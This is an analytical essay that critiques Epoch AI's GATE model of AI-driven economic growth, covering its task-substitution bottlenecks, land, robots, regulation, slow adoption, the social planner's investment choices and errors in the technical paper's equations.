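GATE also keeps the list of tasks fixed. Golub suggested that automation might create new work, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. Benzell could imagine new tasks appearing faster than AI learns to do them, though he did not think this the most likely outcome. In a model where every task is necessary, new human tasks would be new bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti similarly note that adding tasks to their own model could easily reduce output. They avoid the problem by treating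 inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. For example, they treat a tractor as a new way to till the soil.

### The run with all three add-ons

Potlogea and Ho reply that the Baumol effect, which sceptics often treat as a major restraint on growth, was even weaker in the simulations than they had expected. They say that much tighter bottlenecks typically do not prevent a massive acceleration, but their essay gives no growth figures for those runs. The table supports them if people can change tasks, since the gain is still 22% at the tightest setting.

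Their main evidence is the run with all three add-ons turned on, in which growth still reaches 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated. In that run, the research wedge is 10, slightly above the default of 8, and investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. This counters the complaint that GATE's results depend on frictionless labour markets, or at least that they depend on that assumption alone.

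This run does not address the complaint about rho, because its published settings list no change to rho. With immobile workers, rho at −0.65 and other capital again fixed, the formula implies that output grows each year by at most the percentage of remaining human tasks that AI takes over that year. When 40% of tasks are already automated, growth of 12% would therefore require AI to take over 12% of the remaining tasks in a year, or about seven percentage points of all tasks. At the same pace of automation, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3 would give growth of about 3.3%, and a rho of −5 would give 1.6%. A full simulation would give somewhat different figures, because investors would also change their plans.

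The run that Potlogea and Ho present as their cautious case stays well above ordinary growth partly because it keeps the bottleneck fairly loose. They worry, with some reason, that adding more and more restraints amounts to forcing the model to produce a particular answer. But tightening the bottleneck by changing rho would not add a restraint, because rho is already in the model. The evidence for its default value is also poor.

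Rho matters less and less near full automation. As the set of human tasks shrinks towards nothing, the formula gives ever larger output at any permitted value of rho, which helps explain why the add-on run still reaches explosive growth around that point. The bottleneck can delay the acceleration, but in GATE it disappears once AI can do everything.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones, whom Epoch thanks for comments on GATE, has since argued for strong bottlenecks in more detail than any of GATE's reviewers. He calls them weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. For example, he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. In his view, faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains.

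In a preliminary draft dated March 2026, he and Tonetti first consider what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 18%.

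Jones and Tonetti use the same formula as Epoch's 2.25 example, but with a different elasticity. With Epoch's default elasticity, their 18% gain would be 87%. Their calculation also leaves displaced workers idle. If everyone in cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and was equally good at them, the gain would be about 48% even at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity. Because the results depend on these assumptions, the 18% figure is not a hard ceiling, nor is Epoch's example a forecast.

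Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. Better machines on the same tasks add little, because the other tasks hold output back. Most of the growth came from moving more tasks to machines, which improve at them by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people do. To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when each became automated. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines drops from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1.

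They then simulate the future, with automation and research speeding each other up. In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the past seventy years, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is above 6% in 2030, approaches 10% in 2040, and becomes infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year.

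These results have changed between versions. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a talk that the two gave in February, in which explosive growth was delayed by about 75 years. By July, growth in the fastest scenario was 13% in 2040, according to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The post predicts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for.

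Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that progress in the model raises productivity on all tasks together, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating digital workers as a separate kind of labour that investment can multiply, which would relieve the main restraint on growth. GATE already treats them this way, but his first objection also applies to GATE, because its order of automation is fixed and investors can only bring the whole sequence forward.

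GATE and the weak-links model differ most in how fast automation proceeds. In Jones and Tonetti's historical account, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year across American business, and 4.2% in the computer industry. In GATE's default run, the automated share of tasks rises from 10% to 30% in two years, which means AI takes over about 12% of the remaining tasks each year. New AI labour also becomes plentiful in GATE much faster than machines improve in the weak-links model, because the computing power needed for each digital worker can fall 100,000-fold as training grows.

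With automation at its historical pace of 1.7%, GATE's formula gives growth of at most 2.8% a year, assuming the default rho and workers who move freely between tasks. At GATE's pace of automation, even Jones and Tonetti's lower elasticity of substitution allows growth of about 12% a year. As long as workers can change tasks, GATE's growth surge in 2027 therefore depends more on the speed of automation than on the value of rho.

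## Physical work, scarce resources and slow adoption

In GATE, an AI system that can do a job starts doing it as soon as there is enough computing power to run it. It doesn't need a robot body, a licence or a reorganised office, and by default land is never scarce. Epoch AI acknowledges most of these omissions. Some of them bear directly on growth in 2027, while others would matter only once the economy was many times larger.

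### The production function

Equation 25 of the technical paper calculates gross world product from three inputs:

output = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

T is the labour input, which the task formula calculates from human and digital workers. K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, worth $450 trillion at the start. F is a fixed factor, something like land or natural resources, that investment cannot increase. A is total factor productivity, which stays constant. The weights α and μ set how strongly output responds to capital and to the fixed factor, and labour gets the remaining weight. By default α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so labour's weight is 0.65 and the fixed factor has no effect on output.

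The formula produces a single all-purpose good that people can consume or the planner can turn into machines, chips or research. Apart from adjustment costs, a unit of output is worth the same in every use, so a surge in cheap legal advice can be turned into chip factories as easily as a surge in steel.

When μ is zero, doubling both labour input and capital doubles output, however large the economy is. Investment can multiply digital workers, so no input in the production function has to stay scarce after full automation.

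### Land and energy

Users can raise μ to as much as 0.3. Doubling labour input and capital then raises output by only 62%, and increasing both tenfold raises it fivefold. Each extra machine or digital worker adds less than the one before, because they all share the same land. Growth slows, but output still has no upper limit.

Fradkin was not satisfied with this treatment of scarcity. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* he mentioned beachfront property, economists' standard example of something AI can hardly increase, and said that such resources should restrict the economy more and more as everything else becomes plentiful. Benzell proposed making the fixed factor a gross complement to the other inputs, so that its share of income would rise as they became abundant. GATE's Cobb–Douglas formula does not allow this because it keeps each input's share of income constant. With μ at 0.3,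 the owners of the fixed factor would receive 30% of world income however scarce it became.

Benzell drew a parallel with his own work with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which the scarce resource is people who know how to put AI to use, and their income rises as AI improves. He thought the pay of chief executives already showed something similar.

This table compares output under the three treatments, as a multiple of its starting level. The last column assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 between the fixed factor and everything else, about the same as GATE's default between tasks.

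| Growth in labour input and capital | Fixed factor off (default) | Weight of 0.3 in GATE | Starting share of 30%, gross complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 25 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4 |

Benzell's change barely affects the first doubling but greatly affects later growth. The later effect depends on the share of income that fixed resources start with. If that share is 5% instead of 30%, the ceiling on output rises from about 6 times its starting level to about 100 times. Scarce land therefore gives good reason to doubt GATE's long-run projections but little reason to doubt its figure for 2027.

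Raising μ, the weight on land, in the interactive version does reduce early growth, but mostly because automation then affects a smaller part of the economy, not because land is scarce. The extra weight comes entirely out of labour's, which falls from 0.65 to 0.35. As a result, the output gain from raising the automated share from 10% to 30%, with other capital fixed, falls from 51% to 25%, or from 23% to 12% a year over two years. Adding land while keeping labour's weight would require lowering capital's too, for example to 0.2 with μ at 0.15, and the early gain would then return to 51%.

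Fradkin also wondered whether the model counted the energy that AI workers need. Benzell thought energy might belong in the fixed factor, but by default that factor has no effect. The compute module has a separate limit based on the heat that chips give off, which Epoch AI's documentation sets at 1% of the energy the Earth gives off in a year, about a hundred times what humanity uses now. Epoch's ceiling on chip efficiency also assumes that electricity could fall from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour. Neither figure accounts for the difficulty of connecting data centres to the power grid in the near term. Epoch says a later version could include electricity supply.

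Two of GATE's developers, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier reviewed nine arguments against very fast growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They remained uncertain about regulation and about bottlenecks in land, energy and capital. GATE's default run leaves out that uncertainty by setting μ to zero.

### Spending that moves to slow sectors

Economists usually describe the Baumol effect in terms of what people buy. The long comment under Mowshowitz's piece argued that because GATE has only one good, its consumers cannot shift their spending from products that AI makes cheap to products that it doesn't. The commenter thought the Baumol effect was by far the most convincing argument against explosive growth and quoted two economists who had reviewed an earlier report on the subject by Tom Davidson.

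One of them, Dietrich Vollrath, begins by observing that people want some of everything. They may swap one pair of shoes for another, but they will not give up live concerts because shoes have become cheap. When shoes become much easier to make, their price falls faster than purchases rise, so total spending on them shrinks. Overall productivity growth is an average across products, weighted by spending, so the products that improve fastest count for less and less, and overall growth drifts towards the rate of the slowest-improving products.

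The other was Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-links model). He pointed to farming, which once made up about half of GDP and now makes up a couple of per cent in rich economies. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine, but such harvests add little to national output because corn has become so cheap. He thought the same had happened with computing.

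To see how strong the effect can be, suppose an economy divides its spending equally between two sectors. Output grows by 30% a year in one, perhaps software and online services, and by 1% in the other, perhaps housing and personal care. The table shows the results if people substitute between the two about as easily as GATE's tasks substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.6), and if they substitute much less easily (0.3).

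| Years from start | Fast sector's share of spending (0.6) | Overall growth (0.6) | Overall growth (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 31% | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 16% | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Vollrath is right about where growth ends up, but at the higher elasticity this economy is still 2.4 times its original size after ten years, compared with 1.3 times at ordinary growth of 3%. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argues more generally that such bottlenecks often still permit a large one-off rise in output, which means fast growth if automation happens quickly. At the lower elasticity, however, the economy is only 1.5 times its original size after ten years, and the acceleration is very brief.

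The complaint that GATE excludes all this by construction is overstated. Its task formula gives the same results as an economy in which each task makes its own product and consumers buy all of them, with the same elasticity of substitution between every pair. In GATE, when bookkeeping becomes cheap, its share of spending falls and nursing's rises, as in Vollrath's argument.

Because GATE has only one good, it does leave out other things that matter. All output comes from the same mixture of labour, capital and land, although a house needs far more land than a tax return does. People in the model also do not change what they want as they grow richer. The technical paper lists such income effects among its omissions, and Epoch AI says that adding links between easily automated products and harder ones could make the Baumol effect more severe. Some services may also stay unautomated because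 customers want a person to provide them, but GATE does not include this preference and assumes that AI eventually does every task. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Mowshowitz quotes, expected AI to remain worse than the best people at giving massages, performing Shakespeare and apologising.

Vollrath also observed that people don't have to use higher productivity to produce more. If AI made farmland ten times as productive, a society with enough food might farm a tenth of the land and return the rest to nature. That would be a remarkable achievement, but farm output would not grow. GATE leaves little room for such a choice because its model of demand has no trade-off between consumption and leisure, so people cannot use their gains to work shorter weeks.

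In the thread, a reply to the comment argued that fast growth doesn't require AI to improve every product equally, only that the slowest important sectors improve fast enough. It added that the same reasoning about slow sectors would have led people in a farming society to conclude that 3% growth was impossible, so anyone who relies on it has to say how slow the bottleneck will be. This is a fair demand, because in the two-sector example, overall growth would settle at 10% if housing and care grew by 10% a year. The disagreement is then about how fast AI can improve activities such as building, repairing and caring, most of which involve physical work.

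### Robots

GATE does not model robots and treats physical work like any other kind, so a digital worker needs only computing power to lay bricks. In its release post, Epoch AI conceded that AI would in practice need equipment such as robots to do physical work, and that leaving this out leads to some unrealistic predictions. According to the technical paper, the model leaves it out because separating manual from mental tasks would make the model harder to compute, and because there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks and the economics of robotics.

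In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell argued that full automation would mean replacing nearly all of today's equipment with a completely different set, whereas GATE treats all physical capital outside computing as interchangeable. Fradkin compared robots to cars, which are also complicated to build in large numbers, and noted that the world still hasn't electrified its car fleet.

When the automated share rises from 10% to 30%, AI becomes able to do work that occupies about 800 million of the 3.6 billion workers in GATE. If half of that work is physical and one robot can replace four people because it can work through the night, the world would need roughly 100 million robots. At 25,000 dollars each, they would cost 2.5 trillion dollars, a little over 2% of a year's world output. The world could afford that, but would struggle to build so many robots quickly. Carmakers build roughly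 90 million vehicles a year, but factories worldwide installed only a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024. At that rate, installing 100 million would take nearly two centuries.

Robot production can grow quickly from a small base, and the first tasks AI takes over may need few robots or none. Benzell estimated that remote work, which needs no new physical equipment, makes up about 25% of employment. He concluded that 20% growth in 2027 would require AI to take over all remote work, and he did not believe this could happen in time.

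GATE's own formula gives a similar result. With other capital again fixed, if the automated share rose from 10% to 25% and stopped there, output could rise by at most 35% if people moved freely into physical jobs, and by 20% if they stayed where they were. Spread over two years, those gains equal 16% and 10% a year. So a shortage of robots does not by itself rule out double-digit growth for a year or two, if firms automate office work extraordinarily fast.

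Robots become much more important after the first surge. Explosive growth in the default run requires AI to do at least half of all tasks, about twice the share of work that can be done remotely. To reach that level, manufacturers would have to expand robot production on a scale that GATE does not account for. Adding robots to the model would therefore slow growth more in the years after the first surge than during it.

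### New tasks

Earlier waves of automation created occupations that nobody had foreseen, which supports critics who expect people to find new work. Epoch AI notes that some commentators expect new human tasks to prevent full automation. It kept the model's list of tasks fixed to simplify the computation, and because it had relatively little interest in labour markets. Golub wanted the paper to discuss how leaving out new tasks affects its main predictions, but did not insist on a new module.

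The effect depends on a race between two rates. Suppose AI takes over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, while the total number of tasks grows by 2% a year and people do all the new ones at first. The automated share then settles at a level below 100%:

long-run automated share = takeover rate / (takeover rate + rate of new tasks)

The automated share of tasks would settle at 86% if the takeover rate stayed at the default run's early level of about 12% a year, and at 46% if it matched the historical rate of 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business. Both shares exceed the level of about 30% at which GATE's acceleration begins, so new tasks could keep people in work indefinitely without stopping the acceleration.

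Even the 86% ceiling holds only if AI takes time to learn each new task, but a system that can already do all existing work might do new work from the first day. Part of Benzell's objection was that labour's falling share of income is built into GATE, so nobody should present it as a prediction. Fradkin thought the assumption was probably reasonable, but Benzell wanted a model in which the share could rise.

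### Regulation

Rules may prevent a hospital from using an AI system that can do a doctor's job. GATE leaves out such rules, which worried Mowshowitz. Epoch AI says later versions might include laws that keep AI out of certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge.

The paper suggests ways to study policy, such as capping the size of training runs or taxing computer hardware. These measures delay more capable AI, but they do not represent rules against using AI that already exists. Benzell asked for a control that would represent such rules by changing how much automation a given amount of computing power produces. The control could stand for occupational licensing, safety checks or other rules, and a policymaker could adjust it.

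If a small part of the economy were permanently reserved for people, the effect on growth would depend on whether workers could move into it and how easily other tasks could substitute for the reserved ones. Suppose the law reserves 5% of tasks and AI supplies unlimited labour for the rest. With GATE's default settings and other capital fixed, output could still grow more than a hundredfold, because the entire human workforce would move into the reserved 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but it is unrealistic to expect billions of people to become judges and lawyers. If people cannot change tasks, output can reach at most 18 times its starting level. If tasks are also closer complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output can little more than double.

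Regulators could affect growth in 2027 without banning anything. A three-year approval process would keep a system available at the start of 2025 out of use until 2028. GATE's critics and developers agree that such delays are likely, but nobody in the debate has estimated how much of the economy they would cover.

### Slow change inside firms

Even without legal obstacles, a firm that buys an AI system may need years to benefit from it. Fradkin brought up the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. Statisticians count the costs of this work but do not count the better organisation it creates as output, so measured productivity stalls or falls at first. It climbs later, when the better organisation produces more goods and services, which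 makes its path on a graph look like the letter J.

In GATE, the planner assigns computing power each year to every task that AI can do, and the digital workers are fully productive at once. If firms instead needed five years to make use of the rise in the automated share from 10% to 30%, the 51% gain would amount to 8.6% a year. Over ten years, it would be 4.2% a year, which is fast but has been seen in developing countries.

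If every firm took exactly five years to adopt each new ability, the surge of 2027 would arrive in 2032, just as strong as before. Slow adoption lowers the peak only when some firms and industries take much longer than others, as they usually do. As an extreme case, Benzell said that growth of this size would have to reach people who mine ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa as well as people in offices. If AI keeps improving while firms reorganise, they will also have more abilities to adopt later, so slow adoption is a stronger argument against GATE's dates than against its claim that growth eventually accelerates.

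Benzell gave another reason why official figures might miss early gains, which is that GDP records improvements in quality poorly, especially in digital services. Partly for this reason, he did not entirely rule out growth above 20% in 2027. He thought economists looking back a century later might conclude that life had been improving much faster than the statistics showed. GATE's output figure makes no separate allowance for quality, so it can't be used to distinguish real improvements from measured ones.

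The J-curve also makes evidence from 2025 and 2026 hard to interpret. Fradkin said in May 2025 that many organisations were already reorganising around AI but that this did not yet show in growth. Widespread use of AI alongside ordinary growth could mean that firms are building up to a later boom, or that AI is not very useful to them. Evidence from robotics is clearer, because a factory cannot use robots it has not yet built. Fradkin suggested that the gains from reorganisation might appear in output five or ten years later. For the work firms were doing when he spoke, that would be between about 2030 and 2035, well after the year for which GATE became known.

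## How the model decides what to invest

GATE sets investment by calculating the path of spending that a social planner would choose to give people the most welfare over time. In its default run, the world invests about 25 trillion dollars in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. The model leaves out slow adoption and shortages of robots, either of which would give investors a reason to hold back if they expected it.

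### The planner's problem

Equation 19 of the technical paper defines what the planner maximises. In slightly simplified form, it adds up the following quantity over all future years t:

e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person and g is population growth, which gives more weight to years with more people. The discount rate β, 5% by default, sets how much less the planner cares about welfare that comes later. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. At that value, doubling someone's consumption reduces the welfare they gain from a further dollar to 37% of what it was.

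Each year the planner divides world output among five uses: consumption, computing hardware, research on better chips, research on better algorithms, and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner also splits computing power between training AI systems and running them. The shares in each split must add up to 100%, which leaves five independent decisions a year. Formulas determine everything else, such as which tasks people do.

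Epoch AI solves for about 160 years of these decisions at once, which are represented by some 800 numbers, and keeps the first 80 years. A computer starts from a guess, calculates total welfare, and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers in the direction that increases it. This method, gradient descent, can get stuck on a plan that no small change would improve, even if a very different plan would be better. The paper does not explain how Epoch AI guards against that, and a drafting note left in the published appendix suggests adding an explanation. In its guide to the interactive version, Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether it persists. Greenblatt tried one set of values, and the simulation never finished.

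The planner perfectly foresees the future cost of computing as well as the automation curve. Economists often assume only rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts can be wrong but not systematically wrong. Foresight matters a great deal in GATE, because AI cannot do any new tasks until the largest training run has grown about 230-fold. An investor who judged AI by its results up to that point would see little reason to spend trillions of dollars on it.

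### The return that justifies saving

Suppose the planner moves a dollar from consumption this year to investment. People lose a dollar's worth of welfare now and gain the dollar plus its return later. Later consumption counts for less because of the discount rate, and for less again if people have become richer by then. On the best path, the return exactly makes up for both:

required return = β + η × growth of consumption per person

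If consumption grows by 3% a year, the default values give a required return of about 9%. The required return rises to 34% (5% + 1.45 × 20%) at 20% growth and to nearly 49% at 30%. Faster growth makes the planner more reluctant to save, because the people who benefit will be much richer than those who give up consumption.

Fradkin raised this issue in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, asking whether people who expected a utopia would stop saving. Benzell thought GATE included the effect but might understate it. He also complained that welfare in the model reaches its maximum at about 2.5 times the American standard of living. When η is above 1, welfare does have an upper limit, but it approaches that limit gradually. A tenfold rise in consumption provides about 65% of all the welfare that further growth could add, and a hundredfold rise provides 87%. The planner therefore gives most weight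 to the first few doublings.

For the default value of η, Epoch AI started from a review of 2,735 estimates of how willing households are to shift consumption over time. The review implied a value of about 1.7, but Epoch AI chose a lower one because households in richer countries seem more willing to shift consumption. For the default value of β, it used the discount rates that governments apply to public projects, typically 3% to 7% in developed countries.

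The choice of β looks like a mistake. Epoch calls these government figures consumption discount rates, which are rates for valuing future money, so they correspond to the whole required return, not to β alone. GATE then adds the allowance for growth on top, so its planner requires 9% even at ordinary growth, which is above the range Epoch cites. Correcting the mistake would make the planner more patient and probably increase investment, so the mistake can't explain why the simulated world spends so much more than the real one.

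### The cost of building chips quickly

Adjustment costs restrain the planner more directly. Equation 7 of the technical paper gives the cost of adding chips within a year:

cost = (Q / H) × ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1) / (χ × a)

Q is the existing stock of computing power and H is the computing power that a dollar buys, so Q/H is the price of replacing the whole stock without adjustment costs. x is the amount of new chips as a fraction of that stock. By default, the exponent χ is 4 and the timescale a is two years. Adding as many chips as already exist then costs (3^4 − 1)/8 = 10 times the price without adjustment costs.

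| New chips in one year, as a share of the existing stock | Average price, as a multiple of the price without adjustment costs |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |
| 300% | 100 |

About 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so buying new stock equal to 30% of it only keeps it constant, and buying 100% leaves it 70% larger. Ordinary capital is much easier to expand. Adding as many buildings and machines as already exist would cost only one and a half times the normal price.

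Epoch based the two-year timescale on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. It chose the exponent by judgement, reasoning that the stock of chips must be harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which economists often use an exponent of 2. Epoch allows values from 3 to 5, which make the price of doubling the stock about 4 to 24 times normal. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub said the paper should explain its formula for adjustment costs, since many of its readers would not be macroeconomists.

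The formula makes the planner start early. Quadrupling the stock in one year costs ten times as much as doubling it in each of two years, if one ignores wear and falling prices. A planner who knows that the world will need far more chips in 2027 saves money by starting in 2025.

However, the formula doesn't penalise a sudden jump in spending. The cost depends on how fast the stock of chips grows, so it is the same whether spending the year before was 200 billion dollars or 20 trillion. Some macroeconomic models add a cost for changes in spending itself, including the model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters that Epoch cites to support its value for η. Such a cost would make GATE's planner spread an increase in spending over several years.

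Epoch's starting values imply that the first surge of investment buys few chips for the money. The initial stock of 10^28 FLOP a year would cost only 10 billion dollars at the initial price of 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar. According to equation 7, spending 200 billion dollars in a year would add 1.3 times the existing stock, and spending 25 trillion would add 5.4 times, so the planner would pay 125 times as much for about four times as many chips. The default run understates what the surge would buy, because with a starting stock ten times larger, which is closer to the estimates of world computing power that Epoch consulted, the same 25 trillion dollars would buy five times as many chips.

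### Three figures for AI investment

Epoch has published three figures for AI investment in the default run, and they do not all measure the same thing:

| Where it appears | Share of world output | What it covers | In dollars, from 110 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release post, main findings | Over 10% | Computing hardware, including chip factories and data centres | Over 11 trillion |
| Release post, limitations | 20% | AI development at the start | 22 trillion |
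| Essay of June 2025 | 24% | AI investment at the start | 26 trillion |

The lowest figure is a minimum for hardware alone, so it is compatible with the other two, which presumably also include research. Epoch AI gives the 20% as "nearly $20T/year" and Potlogea and Ho give the 24% as $25 trillion, so both rounded loosely. Neither explains the rise from 20% to 24%. Epoch AI listed the 20% among the model's unrealistic predictions, while Potlogea and Ho presented the $25 trillion as one of their two main lessons.

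By Epoch's figures, the world saves about 27% of its output. GATE assumes that ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, wears out at 6.5% a year, and replacing it takes about the same share of output. To put another 24% of output into AI, the planner would therefore have to cut consumption by a third or leave most worn-out capital unreplaced. Epoch AI reports that substantial resources move from conventional capital to chip factories and data centres in the simulations.

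Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's willingness to do this to the size of the potential gain. The world's workers earn about 50 trillion dollars a year, and under full automation much of that would go to the owners of AI, so it could be worth spending huge sums to automate sooner. This reasoning fits a private investor better than it fits the planner. The owners of AI gain when wages shift to them from workers, but the planner counts everyone's consumption, so only extra output matters to it.

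The extra output is of similar size. Raising the automated share from 10% to 30% increases output by at most 51%, or $56 trillion a year. Suppose this requires investing $25 trillion a year for two years. If the gain would never come without that investment, the return is about 80% a year, far above the 34% that the planner requires when consumption grows by 20%.

But computing power would keep growing without the surge in spending, so the surge mostly brings the gain forward. If it does so by two years, the return is about 50%. If it saves only one year, the return is about 8%, and the planner would do better to wait. The return also falls if the gain is smaller. When workers cannot change tasks, the same step raises output by 29% at most, and bringing it forward by two years returns only 13%. The 25 trillion dollar figure is therefore at least as uncertain as the automation curve and production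 formula behind it, and reasons to doubt the growth figures are also reasons to doubt that the spending would be worthwhile.

### One saver for the whole world

Benzell considered the planner the model's most important limitation. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, he said he had advised Besiroglu a year earlier to let users set the saving rate. In his view, the model's welfare calculations serve only to determine how much the world saves, and do so in an unrealistic and confusing way. Users with a view about whether saving will rise or fall could enter it directly and cite the research behind it.

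He gave several reasons for thinking that a single global decision-maker gets saving wrong. Countries disagree about where production should take place and how much to invest. People save at some stages of life and spend at others. Governments can run large deficits or avoid them, which changes how much a country saves. Fradkin added that investment would be very different if a government launched an AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

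Benzell put most weight on who receives the income. Workers now earn about two-thirds of it, but after full automation all of it would go to the owners of capital, who may save more or less of each extra dollar than workers do. The feedback loop would slow if owners spent more, leaving less for the next generation of chips, and speed up if they reinvested nearly everything. GATE cannot show either effect because it pools everyone's income.

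These are good reasons to distrust the planner's saving rate, but holding saving at today's 27% of output would not rule out the 25 trillion dollar investment in AI. The planner could still put 24% of output into AI and neglect everything else. To prevent this, the user would also need to set AI's share of investment. GATE would then show the consequences of a given level of spending, which is useful, but it could no longer indicate whether the world should spend more.

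Fradkin had no strong opinion on the saving rate. He pointed out that nearly all of Charles Jones's papers also use a single representative person, and he and Benzell had found those papers very useful. He did not mind this simplification in the first macroeconomic model to include effective compute, though he did not think it was adequate.

Epoch AI used a planner partly to avoid arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. It accepts that this leaves out competition between AI companies and the possibility that a dominant company might delay or rush the release of a new ability. GATE also produces no wages, prices or interest rates, so critics have less to compare with the real economy. Epoch lists a version with markets among its priorities for future work.

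### Races, taxes and harms

Golub explained to Epoch that a competitive market makes the same choices as a planner if people can trade every good and insure against every risk, and if no one's actions affect others without payment. He said that research is the exception, because a discovery benefits people who did not pay for it. Markets for patents and other intellectual property could in principle correct this, but only if inventors earned enough from them.

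On the podcast, Benzell and Fradkin discussed two departures from this ideal. Benzell expected racing companies to duplicate training. Fradkin thought underinvestment was likely because companies cannot capture all the gains from a technology with so many uses, and guessed that this effect was the larger of the two.

The two effects can occur together, and both make AI progress slower than it would be under the planner. Duplication reduces what each dollar achieves, and companies invest less when they can't capture the benefits. The effects push total spending in opposite directions, though, because a race can make companies spend more than the prize is worth to them as a group. Total spending could therefore match GATE's even if progress is slower.

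Golub suggested that Epoch study such effects by adding several wedges to the model. Economists use wedges to represent taxes, subsidies and similar distortions as gaps between what an investment is worth to society and what it is worth to whoever pays for it. One wedge could represent government subsidies for investment that makes workers more productive. Another could represent companies overinvesting at first to secure a future monopoly in markets where the winner takes nearly everything, which works like a subsidy to research. Golub thought wedges could change the timing of automation considerably and called this work "the lowest-hanging fruit".

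He also objected to the assumption that companies do too little AI research. Their work can harm people who have no say in it, through loss of control over weapons and biological hazards or through political instability. If those harms are large enough, slower development would be better for society. GATE's planner does not include these harms, so its "optimal" investment is optimal only if AI is harmless. Potlogea and Ho accept that any case for more investment has to be weighed against such harms.

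### Testing the research wedge

GATE already includes one wedge, the add-on that makes the planner undervalue research on chips and algorithms. Potlogea and Ho set this wedge to 10 and found that AI investment in 2025 barely changed. They concluded that uncaptured benefits do not seem to fully explain the difference between the model and reality.

The test is much weaker than the number 10 suggests. GATE divides research spending by the wedge, ξ, and then calculates progress:

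perceived progress = a constant × (research spending / ξ)^λ

By default λ is 0.14, so returns diminish very steeply. Doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. A wedge of 10 divides perceived research spending by ten, but this lowers perceived progress and the perceived payoff from an extra dollar by only 28%, since 10^(−0.14) is about 0.72.

If companies captured only a tenth of the benefits, their payoff would be 90% smaller. Producing the same drop in GATE would require a wedge of about 14 million. With the value of better technology held constant, the planner would cut research spending by about 31% under a wedge of 10, but by about 93% if the payoff fell by 90%. The wedge also does not change the payoff from buying chips, so it affects hardware spending only indirectly. The essay does not divide the 25 trillion dollars between hardware and research, so it is unclear how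 much a stronger wedge would reduce the total.

Potlogea and Ho's result is therefore poor evidence about why real companies spend less. Their broader claim that growth is robust to the problem is better supported. Even if research spending fell by 93%, chips and algorithms would improve only about 31% more slowly, because in GATE most of the progress comes from the first dollars spent on research.

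Equation 31, which should give the perceived effect of an extra dollar of research on chips, also contains an error. It omits a factor of 1/ξ that the chain rule requires, and equation 32 omits the same factor for algorithms. As printed, a wedge of 10 would make research look about seven times more rewarding, when the wedge is meant to make it look less rewarding. The online documentation repeats the formula. This is probably only a misprint, because the computer solves the model from the equations for progress and doesn't need this one.

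Epoch's descriptions of the add-on also conflict. In the appendix to the technical paper, the planner makes a complete plan using the wrong payoffs. The simulation then follows that plan using the true effectiveness of research, and the planner never revises it, however good the results. In the online documentation, Epoch instead says the wedge also reduces what research achieves for society, which would make the add-on more cautious.

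### Testing investor uncertainty

The investor-uncertainty add-on replaces the single automation curve with several, which differ only in the maximum share of tasks that AI can automate. The planner chooses the plan with the highest expected welfare and drops a curve once automation has passed that curve's maximum.

In Epoch's documentation, investors begin with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that the limit is 80%, and a 20% chance that there is no limit. Once AI passes the halfway mark, only the last two possibilities remain. The documentation divides the discarded 50% equally between them, giving 55% and 45%. The technical paper instead keeps their relative odds, as the standard rule for updating probabilities requires, giving 60% and 40%. The difference is small, but it is unclear which rule the interactive version uses.

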